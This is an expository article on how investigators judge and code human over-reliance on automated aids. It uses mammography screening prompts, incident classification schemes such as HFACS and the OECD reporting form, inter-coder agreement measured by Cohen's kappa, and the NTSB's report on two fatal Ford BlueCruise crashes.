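The example also shows why not every accepted error should count as over-reliance. Even the rational decision-maker follows wrong advice six times, because the AI is wrong on six of the clear films and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If a warning about over-reliance led Reader A to follow the AI only 60 times, without getting any better at choosing when, the number of right decisions would fall to 57.

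The framework still depends on value judgements. The example treats all errors as equally bad, and the best policy would change if a missed cancer counted as worse than a needless recall. The framework also assumes a rational decision-maker who knows how often the AI is right on clear and blurred films, which a real reader may have had no chance to learn. Because it requires many decisions, an investigator could use it to compare readers or examine a year's work in one clinic, but not to separate the causes of a single missed cancer.

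Guo and colleagues extended the approach in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025). Their framework estimates how much decisions could improve if people, or the AI, made full use of a particular piece of information that their present decisions don't reflect. In the example, it could show that Reader B fails to use blurring. This is more useful than a single figure for poor discrimination because it suggests what to show the reader.

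### Words that restate the behaviour

Even when an operator has fallen below a clear standard, "over-reliance" may not explain why. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as a behaviour but also describe it as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, which adds a cause. That cause would be wrong for an operator who distrusts the aid but has no time to check it. They also list saving time and reducing workload among the other influences on reliance.

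Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a more general objection to such explanations, using complacency as their main example. Sidney Dekker had also co-written the reassessment of the Royal Majesty grounding. A folk model, in their usage, is an everyday explanation that researchers adopt without the evidence they would normally demand. Their argument can be set out in steps:

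1. A scientific explanation breaks a large concept down into smaller parts that people can measure.
2. Writers on complacency replace it with other large concepts, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which are no easier to measure.
3. Nobody observes complacency directly. Investigators infer it from behaviour, often from the same missed check that they want to explain.
4. No observation can then count against the explanation. An operator who missed the signal was complacent, and one who noticed it was not.
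5. Since nothing can refute the concept, people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.
6. Complacency therefore gives the behaviour a new name without explaining it.

According to Aerossurance, Innes-Jones found that earlier writers had defined complacency in relation to boredom, overconfidence, contentment, trust and over-reliance, among other things. Alberdi and colleagues note that other writers say complacency causes over-reliance. If over-reliance is part of the definition of complacency, it can't also be an effect of it.

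Wiener's 1981 paper, as quoted by Aerossurance, lists experience, training and knowledge among the things that "contribute to complacency". An investigator who accepts this can blame an untrained crew's error on lack of training and a trained crew's error on complacency, so no crew's error counts against complacency as an explanation.

The label can seem convincing even to the people it describes. After a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015, every member of a track team agreed that complacency had been a factor. They had walked back from their work earlier that day without incident and without having the trains stopped, so they assumed that they could do it again after lunch. That assumption explains what they did, and calling it "complacency" adds only disapproval. An investigator could test the explanation by asking whether teams are more careful after a frightening first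 walk.

Some observations can count against complacency, contrary to the claim that none can. Bagheri and Jamieson specified what efficient monitoring would be, and people's monitoring then changed in the opposite direction to what complacency would predict. Someone could still defend the idea by saying that the participants were complacent from the start and only became more practised. But that would give up the prediction that complacency grows with good experience, which is much of what made the idea interesting.

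Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. For the screening reader, these might include how long the search lasted, which areas the reader examined, and how both changed when prompts appeared. This is good advice for an investigator, but in Manzey's experiments, click records couldn't separate people who dismissed a contradictory reading from people who looked at it without taking it in, because the two groups would differ only in what they were thinking.

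### Measuring a state of mind before the error

In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the three concepts in their title against Dekker and Hollnagel, and against a related paper by Dekker and David Woods. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), mental workload and trust with questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals, and that the results are distinct from performance but help to predict it.

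An experimenter can measure situation awareness by pausing a flight simulator, blanking the displays and asking the pilot where the other aircraft are. The pilot answers before any error has occurred, so the error can't influence the score. Poor awareness may do no visible harm while the automation is working, but it should make pilots slower to recover when the automation fails. Critics have charged that concepts like this are impossible to refute, but the prediction would be wrong if pilots with low scores recovered just as quickly as those with high scores.

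The reply shows that a state of mind can be a legitimate scientific concept even though nobody can see it. It offers less support for complacency or over-reliance as explanations, because a valid measure of trust doesn't establish how much trust is too much. Predictions based on trust also describe what usually happens, so they can't show whether trust caused a particular reader to miss a particular cancer.

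The two sides were also thinking of different settings. An experimenter can measure trust or awareness before the automation fails, but an accident investigator usually has only the error to go on. When a reader misses a cancer during screening, for example, nobody has questioned them just beforehand. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is therefore strong against an investigator who infers complacency from a miss, but much weaker against a researcher who measured trust or awareness in advance.

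One advantage of "over-reliance" over "complacency" is that it can describe behaviour without referring to a state of mind, so an investigator who has a standard and a record can check whether it applies. But the "over" does not help explain what caused the error. In the worked example, the reader stops at the same point and misses the same ten cancers whether a found cancer is worth 200 units or 500. Ending the search causes the misses, and whether the reader ends it too soon is a judgement about what the reader should have done.

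### When over-reliance can be entered as a cause

An investigator who writes that over-reliance caused an error is therefore making both a causal claim and a judgement. The entry is justified only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The aid was wrong or silent, and the operator's action matched its output.
2. The operator would probably have acted correctly without the aid. Evidence for this might come from other readers who find the same cancer on a film without prompts.
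3. Something besides the error itself shows that the operator used the aid's output or silence in place of a search or judgement. A log in which a recall changes to no recall would do, but a high trust rating on its own would not.
4. Someone had set a standard before the event, and the operator knew it or could reasonably have been expected to know it. The master's standing orders on the Royal Majesty, which required officers to report a missing buoy, are an example.
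5. The operator had the time, the information and the equipment to meet that standard, and fell short of it.

The third condition excludes cases in which false prompts only used up the reader's time. The investigator should also be able to name a finding that would have ruled out over-reliance, such as a gaze record showing a full search of the unmarked breast. If the investigator would have recorded over-reliance whatever the gaze record showed, Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies in full.

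When only some of the conditions hold, the investigator can still write something accurate:

| What the evidence supports | What the investigator can write |
|---|---|
| The tool left the cancer unmarked and the reader did not recall the woman | "The tool and the reader both missed the cancer" |
| Readers without the tool usually find this cancer | "Something went wrong in the original reading, and the tool may have contributed" |
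| The reader also stopped searching because there was no prompt | "The reader ended the search when no prompt appeared, and so missed the cancer" |
| The reader also broke a known rule that required a full search, and had time to follow it | "The reader relied on the tool more than the screening procedure allowed, and so missed the cancer" |

The last entry states the standard, so a colleague who thinks the procedure is too demanding can dispute the judgement without disputing the facts. For the reader with 80 films in the session, the investigator would first have to find out whether the schedule allowed enough time to search each film fully. If it did not, the evidence supports nothing beyond the third entry, and the investigator should record the schedule beside that entry.

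## Coding many incidents with one scheme

An investigator can explain one missed cancer in a sentence or two, but a hospital group or an air force can't easily compare hundreds of incidents described this way. It therefore assigns each incident codes from a fixed list and counts them. The counts then influence what the organisation tries to fix. If the list includes complacency but not false prompts, the counts may show a growing problem with complacency but never one with false prompts.

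### What the schemes sort by

The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by the form of the act. In a slip or lapse, the person means to do the right thing but doesn't carry it out, for example because they forget to search the right breast after a telephone call. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. An analyst can choose between these categories only by knowing what the person intended, which the records rarely show.

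The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) covers the organisation as well as the operator. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it for aviation from Reason's work on how organisations contribute to accidents. It has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influences. Complacency is on the second level, among "adverse mental states" such as fatigue and distraction. An analyst who chooses it therefore treats complacency as a condition that preceded and contributed to the error, even if the error was the only sign of it. The US Department of Defense has its own version, DOD-HFACS, which adds 147 detailed codes called nanocodes, including one for "complacency".

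Medical-device reports to the FDA use a simpler division by event type, such as malfunction, injury or death. Researchers who read the accounts often divide the reports again into device problems and use problems.

AI incident databases mostly classify the system and the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates schemes that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify what harm it caused. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, offers an optional scheme of each kind. The CSET taxonomy, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes harms, and the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy links a system's purpose and technology to technical causes of failure. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found no standard field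 for causes in this database or in AIAAIC, a similar collection.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common form for reporting AI incidents. The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). One mandatory item is how the AI system was related to the incident, with options that include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse".

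### One missed cancer under each scheme

All of these schemes can be applied to the invented record from earlier, in which the tool marked only the left breast and a busy, interrupted reader missed a cancer on the right.

| Scheme | Codes an analyst could choose | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the act | Lapse, if the reader forgot the right breast; mistake, if the reader judged it clear; violation, if the reader knowingly skipped a required search | The reader's memory, judgement or discipline |
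| HFACS, unsafe acts | Skill-based error, with the nanocode "breakdown in visual scan" | The reader's technique |
| HFACS, preconditions | "Complacency" or "cognitive task oversaturation" | The reader's attitude or workload |
| HFACS, supervision | Planned inappropriate operations, if 80 cases were too many | The person who set the schedule |
| Device report | Device problem, because the tool left a cancer unmarked; or use problem, because it performed within its specification | The software or the reader |
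| CSET | Harm to a patient's health | None given |
| GMF | Insufficient training data, as a potential cause | The way the developers trained the software |
| OECD form | "Failure to act", "overreliance and intentional misuse" or "human error" | The tool, the reader or both |

The facts are the same in every row, and several of the codes could be correct together. HFACS and the OECD form both allow an analyst to choose more than one. Problems arise when someone has to pick a single code, or reads a count of one code as if the others had been ruled out.

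The OECD's options overlap a lot. "Failure to act" covers a system that did not detect something it was expected to handle, which fits the missing prompt. Over-reliance means that the user "overly depends" on the system, "disregarding proper oversight", and the OECD's example is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool. Someone filling in the form could reasonably tick this option whenever a person followed wrong advice, without asking whether the person had any reason to doubt it. Someone else could file the same event under "human error", which includes an operator's "inadequate monitoring".

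The option also covers both over-reliance and malicious use, such as using facial recognition to watch people without their consent. A regulator who counted the ticks would therefore group tired radiologists with people who meant to do harm. The form also asks for a written explanation, so someone could separate the two later, but only by reading the text of each report.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

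If two analysts would give the same incident different codes, the counts depend partly on who did the coding. Organisations can test for this by having two people code the same reports independently. Suppose two analysts read 100 reports and decide whether each describes over-reliance:

| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First analyst: yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
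| **First analyst: no** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 reports out of 100. But they would agree on many even if each had picked 30 reports at random. Both would mark a report 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both would reject it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which makes 58% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the analysts achieved:

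kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement counts as substantial from about 0.6 by a widely used rule of thumb, and these analysts scored slightly below that.

The two analysts agreed on only 20 of the 40 reports that at least one of them labelled as over-reliance. A manager who compared only their totals would miss this disagreement, because each analyst would report 30 cases.

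Percentage agreement is even less informative when a code is rare. Suppose both analysts apply the code to 2 of 100 reports, each applies it to another 4 alone, and neither applies it to the other 90. They agree on 92% of the reports, but kappa is only 0.29 because almost all of the agreement is on reports to which neither applied the code.

A high kappa doesn't show that a code is correct. If a hospital told its analysts to write "over-reliance" whenever a reader missed an unmarked cancer, the analysts could reach a kappa of 1 without finding out why the readers missed those cancers.

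### How well HFACS coders agree

In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) tested the Department of Defense's version of HFACS on 123 US naval aviators training as safety officers. After two hours of hands-on practice with it, 58 of them coded a real aeroplane mishap and 65 coded a real helicopter mishap, choosing from the 147 nanocodes.

O'Connor found that the aviators agreed much better about what had not caused the mishaps than about what had. He scored agreement on each code from 0, when the coders split evenly, to 1, when they were unanimous. He took 0.6 as the minimum for substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of coders to make the same choice. Among the codes that most coders rejected, 72% reached this level for the aeroplane and 88% for the helicopter. Seven codes for the aeroplane and ten for the helicopter were each selected by at least half the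 coders, but none of these 17 reached 0.6.

"Complacency" was one of the more popular codes for the helicopter mishap, chosen by about 80% of the aviators (an agreement score of 0.35) and by the two experts whose coding O'Connor used as a reference. The experts also chose "procedural error", but only 19% of the aviators did. Oddly, more aviators chose an inferred state of mind than something the crew had done. O'Connor could not publish the details of the mishap, so readers can't judge whether the evidence for complacency was good. The aviators may also have agreed because they habitually explain errors that way.

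A second test gave a similar result. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) had 22 military officers code an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. At least half the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes selected as causes, although overall agreement looked good, with a mean multi-rater kappa of 0.75.

These studies led to a dispute about HFACS as a whole. In *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that eight of the papers had not specifically examined reliability and that five of the other six had found it poor. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground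 mishap in October 2015 because the Department of Defense's version of HFACS was unreliable.

Shappell answered that nanocodes "are not HFACS", and that an organisation should use fewer of them before abandoning the framework. This is a fair defence of the 19 broad categories, but it leaves little evidence for or against their reliability. By Burnham's count, only three of the six papers tested the original scheme. Two found it unreliable, and the third, which used two coders, was favourable.

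A larger study, in which Shappell took part, supports him. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 125 safety professionals two days of training and asked them to sort 95 causes of real industrial accidents, five for each category. The researchers found the scheme reliable, both across coders and when the same coders repeated the task two weeks later. Ergai had reported in her 2013 dissertation of the same title that five categories fell below the minimum level of reliability.

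The participants received causes that somebody had already picked out of the accident reports. An analyst normally has to decide what the causes were before sorting them, and Shappell lists this step among the possible reasons for poor agreement in other studies. A high score for sorting alone is therefore weak evidence that two analysts would find the same causes in one report.

Even sorting findings into categories may be less reliable outside a training workshop. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), military air traffic controllers and human factors specialists worked through a training booklet and then coded the findings of 14 incident reports. Agreement on the categories was low in both groups, so specialist knowledge did not ensure it.

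In schemes other than HFACS, coders also tend to agree less as categories get finer. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers independently coded 40 investigations. Kappa was 0.95 for the type of incident and 0.82 for what had gone wrong within that type. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of patients' complaints, a similar measure of agreement was 0.69 for broad areas and 0.55 for specific problems.

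An organisation can't solve this just by using broad categories. "Adverse mental state" may be easier to agree on than "complacency", but it also covers exhaustion and distraction, and an employer would deal with each of these differently. Analysts also find few causes at the broad levels when the investigators whose reports they code say little about management, as is often the case. A low count for organisational influences may therefore only mean that investigators didn't look for them.

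### Reports about machine-learning medical devices

Australian researchers used the division between device and use problems to classify 266 reports that the FDA received between January 2015 and October 2021. All the reports were about devices that use machine learning, meaning software that learned from data. The researchers assigned each event to one category, based on the cause the reporter gave or the most important factor leading up to the event.

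| | Events | Events with harm to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Device problems | 248 (93%) | 33 (13% of these) |
| Use problems | 18 (7%) | 10 (56% of these) |

Most of the device problems arose in acquiring data and had little to do with machine learning. There were 218 such events (82% of the total), and in 203 of them the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical failure. Incorrect results from an algorithm were the main contributor in only 25 events. Of the 18 use problems, 11 were errors in operating a device, such as wrong settings, and 7 were uses the device was not meant for.

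The percentages depend heavily on one model of mammography machine, which accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Without those reports, use problems would make up about a fifth of the total instead of 7%. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* raises the same difficulty for AI incidents in general, namely whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

Use problems were 4.2 times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Makers must report a malfunction that could injure someone even if it didn't, whereas a harmless slip by a user is less likely to come to their attention or to require a report. The use problems in the database are therefore probably more serious than most, which would make the ratio too high for use errors in general. The harms also varied widely in kind, and more than half of the 43 harmful events involved extra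 exposure to X-rays, often because a scan had to be repeated.

Manufacturers submitted 241 of the reports, and they have an interest in what gets blamed. Five reports concerned people who were having a heart attack when a home heart monitor gave the result "normal sinus rhythm". The device could detect some irregular rhythms but was not designed to detect heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed these events to use error. One of the users delayed seeking care because of the result. The researchers classified the events as use problems, although an analyst who thought the message misleading could have argued that they were device problems. The category also doesn't show that the events involved what was earlier called undue reliance on a reassuring output.

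Only one of the 266 reports came from a device listed as computer-assisted detection. Errors with such aids may be rare, but they are also easy to overlook. A scanner that stops halfway through is obviously broken, but a hospital may not connect a missed cancer with the tool by the time the cancer is discovered.

Later work shows that counts of the FDA's own event types are no more reliable as a guide to cause. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 of the 691 devices it covered, made up of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. "Malfunction" in this database can mean little more than that the device gave a wrong result, so these counts don't show that faulty devices caused most of the events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275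 reports, 231 of them filed as malfunctions. The written accounts attributed many of these malfunctions to the user, who in one case had taken a reading with an expired test strip.

Expert review is slow, so Wang, Lyell and colleagues, from the same Australian group, have since tested software that searches the FDA's database for events involving machine learning. The software could find more of the relevant reports, but it can't supply facts that a reporter left out.

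### How much the AI incident databases explain

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, applied the GMF taxonomy to 41 incidents, about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time. The annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident. They marked just over half of their annotations as "potential" rather than "known", so even experts reading about an AI failure could often only guess at the technology behind it.

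According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the full database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET classifications at the time. A count of causes from such a source covers only the incidents that someone chose to annotate.

The causes it does contain mostly concern the software. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the examples of insufficient training data and concept drift, which means that the world has changed since the developers trained the system. These could explain why a tool left a cancer unmarked, but not why the reader then missed it. A researcher who wanted to know how often false prompts take up an operator's time would have to go back to the original reports, and would seldom find the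 answer there.

### Rules for coding these errors

An organisation that wants to learn from its incident counts should code what happened separately from why it happened. For a missed cancer, one field can record the form of the error, such as the reader taking no action when the tool gave no prompt. Another can record the mechanism, such as a search cut short or a raised threshold. Recording over-reliance requires a third field for that judgement and the standard used to make it. Analysts can then agree on the form of an error even when they disagree about its cause.

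The field for mechanisms should accept several entries, since an interruption and two false prompts may both have contributed to an error. It should also accept "unknown" as distinct from "ruled out". *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accident reports, coded a factor as present only if the report explicitly identified something from the factor's description as a cause or contribution. That is a good rule, but the study coded all other factors as absent, so a factor that investigators had examined and dismissed got the same code as one they had never considered. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, requires contributors to fill in fields about the mechanism but marks a field as missing when the evidence doesn't support an entry.

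Coding unknown cases as absent can change the result considerably. Suppose a clinic has 100 missed cancers on unmarked films but gaze records for only 40, and in 10 of those 40 the reader stopped searching early. If the clinic codes the other 90 as absent, it will report that early stopping occurred in 10% of misses. Among the 40 cases with gaze records, the rate is 25%, which may not apply to the other 60.

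Every code should come with the evidence for it, so that another analyst can check it. Two analysts should code a sample independently, and the organisation should calculate their agreement before they discuss their codes. In *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system*, a 2024 adaptation of HFACS for medical errors, two experts coded 180 reports separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Discussion can correct oversights, but the agreed codes no longer show which categories were hard to apply. The organisation should therefore keep both analysts' original codes, and report agreement separately for codes that may lead to action, such as over-reliance.

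Under these rules, the invented record would look like this:

| Question | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | No prompt on the cancer; no recall | The tool's log, the reader's decision and the later biopsy |
| Did false prompts take up the reader's time? | Possible | Two prompts on the other breast; 50 seconds for the whole case |
| Did an interruption contribute? | Possible | One telephone call during the case |
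| Did the reader stop searching because there was no prompt? | Unknown | No gaze record |
| Did the reader drop a recall after seeing the output? | Unknown | No log of a provisional decision |
| Did the reader rely on the tool more than a stated standard allowed? | Not assessed | No evidence yet on whether the schedule left time for a full search |

This case would be counted as a miss with no gaze record and no provisional decision, not as over-reliance. If most of the clinic's files have the same gaps, the clinic can't yet tell which mechanism is most common.

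## How the label steers the choice of remedy

Suppose the clinic ignores the gaps in its records and files the missed cancer under "over-reliance". When its safety committee decides what to change, the label suggests training readers or telling them to rely on the tool less. Alberdi and colleagues warned of this danger.

Their warning is itself a causal claim, but about organisations rather than operators. It implies that the committee would have chosen a different remedy if the same file had carried a different label. A researcher could test this by writing two reports on one missed cancer, identical except for the sentence about the cause. One would contain "the reader over-relied on the tool" and the other "the reader ended the search when no prompt appeared". Several dozen committees would each receive one version at random and propose a remedy. If those with the first version recommended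 training more often, the wording would have caused the difference.

Studies of real investigations mostly count what investigators found and what they recommended. If blame and training often appear together in these counts, the label may have led to the training. Or the operator may have been careless or badly trained, so that both the label and the remedy fit the facts. Investigators may also tend to blame people and, separately, tend to recommend training. Another possibility is that the organisation chose training first, because it is cheap, and described the error to match.

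### What hospitals recommend

American hospitals examine serious events through root cause analysis, in which a small team looks for the conditions that contributed to the event and proposes changes. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from one 750-bed teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. The teams proposed changes in only 106 of the analyses, with an average of 4.7 proposals in each of those.

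Training was the most common proposal, at 20%, followed by process changes (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Kellogg and colleagues concluded that the hospital relied too much on weak measures. However, training and policy reinforcement made up only about 35% of the proposals. The paper gives two totals for the proposals, 731 and 499, and only 499 fits the average.

Two of the cases seem to support Alberdi and colleagues, because a finding of "human error" led to a reminder, while a more specific finding led to a change in how people worked. In the first, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the policy for counting sponges was sound and that human error had played a part, and they proposed reminding staff of the policy at two meetings. In the second, the count was wrong, so staff took an X-ray to look for the missing sponge, but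 the image did not cover the whole abdomen. Those investigators proposed that the surgeon and the radiologist agree on the area to be imaged.

But the investigators in the second case also had a specific fault to correct, and might have proposed the same change whatever they called the error. Investigators could recommend training without criticising anyone's attitude. After air entered a patient's bloodstream during a procedure, for example, the team proposed an annual review of how to treat this complication.

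The hospital's records would have allowed a test of whether labels and remedies are correlated. Each team had to choose a final verdict on the case, and the options included a failure due to "systems" and a failure due to an "individual practitioner". Kellogg and colleagues did not report whether teams that chose the second verdict recommended more training. Even if they did, that would not have shown that the label caused the choice of remedy.

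*Our first review*, an evaluation of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, found that a high proportion of the causes concerned staff behaviour and that most of the recommendations were weak. The reviewers did not attribute the weak recommendations to how the causes were labelled. They pointed to panels that lacked training and expertise in human factors, and to the difficulty of making large changes across the organisation.

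A lack of expertise could produce both the labels and the remedies. In an invented example, panels without a human factors specialist recommend training in 80% of cases, and panels with one do so in 30%. Neither kind of panel considers the label when choosing a remedy.

| | Blamed the operator's attitude | Of these, recommended training | Gave another cause | Of these, recommended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
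| 60 panels without a specialist | 45 | 36 (80%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 40 panels with a specialist | 10 | 3 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All 100 panels | 55 | 39 (71%) | 45 | 21 (47%) |

The label has no effect on whether a panel recommends training, even though the bottom row shows that panels recommended it 71% of the time when they blamed the operator's attitude and 47% of the time when they did not. Banning the word "complacency" from these panels' reports would not change how often they recommend training, but adding a specialist to each panel might.

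Investigators may also have little to work with besides the label. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on safety investigations in health care, describes teams that rely on interviews and meetings for evidence and settle on the first causal factor they find, such as a procedure that someone did not follow. A team that knows only that a reader failed to search the whole film can suggest little more than reminding readers to do so. A more neutral label would not improve the remedy, because the team would still lack the facts.

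### Choosing the cause to fit the remedy

Investigators sometimes have a remedy in mind before they finish looking for causes. In an interview study of 22 accident investigators from several industries in Sweden, many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes that already had a practical remedy. If a hospital can easily run a training session but can't alter the software, an investigator who works this way will look for an error that training could correct. The available remedy then determines the label, the opposite of what Alberdi and colleagues describe.

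The instructions investigators follow can influence both the causes they find and the remedies they propose. An earlier Swedish study of investigation manuals found that each was based on assumptions about how accidents happen, and that the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions. The researchers called this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". The causes then became the list of problems to fix. Investigators instructed to look for lapses of attention will therefore tend to find inattention and propose remedies for it. This supports part of the argument about labels, because a manual's categories are labels chosen in advance. However, the study examined the manuals themselves and did not compare the results when investigators used different ones.

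Even investigators who find a deeper cause may not recommend removing it, since someone else has to agree to the change. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2011) used interviews with 25 Swedish investigators in seven fields to describe four types of resistance to change and how investigators deal with them. An investigator who expects a hospital to reject new software but accept training may recommend training. Anyone who read only the final report might think the investigator believed training was the best remedy.

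Richard Holden, a human factors researcher, argued in 2009 that blaming individuals persists because it is both a basic psychological tendency and a norm in industries such as aviation and health care. If so, the label is partly a result of these habits of thought, and an organisation that stopped using it would still be inclined to blame individuals.

### Two crashes attributed to overreliance

Investigators can also blame an operator's reliance and still direct their remedies elsewhere. The National Transportation Safety Board, which had put overreliance first in its explanation of the Royal Majesty grounding, did this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The report covers two crashes in early 2024 in which drivers of Ford electric cars were using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the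 wheel on certain motorways.

BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed, so it is more than a decision aid. But the driver must still watch for hazards and take over when necessary. If the car does not react to an obstacle, the driver may wrongly assume the road is clear, much as a screening reader may wrongly assume that an unmarked film is normal.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane and killed its driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered away. The road was lit, and the Honda had been in a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. Another driver had swerved round it shortly before.

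The Ford's driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. A camera-based monitor on the steering column tracked his gaze. During the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. He therefore spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen without triggering a new alert.

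He had received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because the glance that set off the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. Even so, he had plainly paid little attention to the road for some time.

In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone. An image taken two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The car's driver monitor recorded him as looking at the road.

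The NTSB's statements of probable cause begin with the drivers. In San Antonio, the NTSB found that the driver failed to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance" on the automation and disengagement from driving. Contributing factors included the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position. In Philadelphia, the NTSB named impairment as well as distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse. Contributing factors included the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

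The evidence that overreliance caused the distraction is weaker than the evidence for the distraction itself. The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was overrelying on the system from his glances, the earlier alerts and his understanding of the system. But drivers also look at navigation screens when driving without automation, and nobody can know how often this man would have done so. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated things when partial automation was on, which makes its explanation plausible but does not confirm it for this driver.

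### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB (2026) headlined its press release "NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes", yet none of its six new recommendations was to train drivers or remind them to pay attention. The NTSB addressed the recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, Ford, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

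| Addressed to | New recommendation | Problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged | Manufacturers had no federal guidance and were making very different choices |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes | Manufacturers learned of some crashes late, so official counts were probably incomplete |
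| NHTSA | Require cars to record alerts, faults and the state of the automation | Investigators lacked important data from before the crashes |
| NHTSA | Require monitors that add up short glances away and can tell the road from a phone held in front of it | The monitors failed to detect both kinds of distraction |
| Ford | Make similar changes to its own monitors | As above |
| Ford | Keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding | Drivers could switch the braking off and set the speed control up to 20 mph over the limit |

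The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for systems that stop or restrict a car when its driver is impaired by alcohol.

The NTSB did not simply ask drivers to take more care because, according to the report, directives and warnings against disengagement have "limited effectiveness". It preferred designs that keep drivers involved, such as one that lets the driver make small steering corrections easily but keeps the car less precisely in the centre of its lane. The NTSB also cites a survey of car owners in which the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. The survey suggests that design and marketing affect how much drivers rely on a system, although different kinds of people may buy each make. An investigator who accepts this can call the driver's behaviour overreliance and still regard the manufacturer as partly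 responsible for it.

The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with BlueCruise was not a factor in either crash. If the drivers already knew that they had to watch the road, telling them again would probably achieve little. The NTSB's conclusion is reasonable for San Antonio, where investigators had evidence of what the driver understood. It has little support for Philadelphia, where investigators could not interview the driver and had no information about how familiar she was with the system.

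The car's adaptive cruise control normally adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead, but above 65 mph it was programmed not to slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this because the sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, making the car brake suddenly in fast traffic. Even the San Antonio driver may not have known about this limitation, which the owner's manual did not mention. Better information might therefore have helped some drivers, though it would not have changed what the car did.

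In every earlier NTSB investigation of a crash involving this level of automation, the probable cause also included inattention or distraction due to overreliance. After those crashes, too, the NTSB asked manufacturers and regulators for better monitoring and for limits on where drivers could use the systems.

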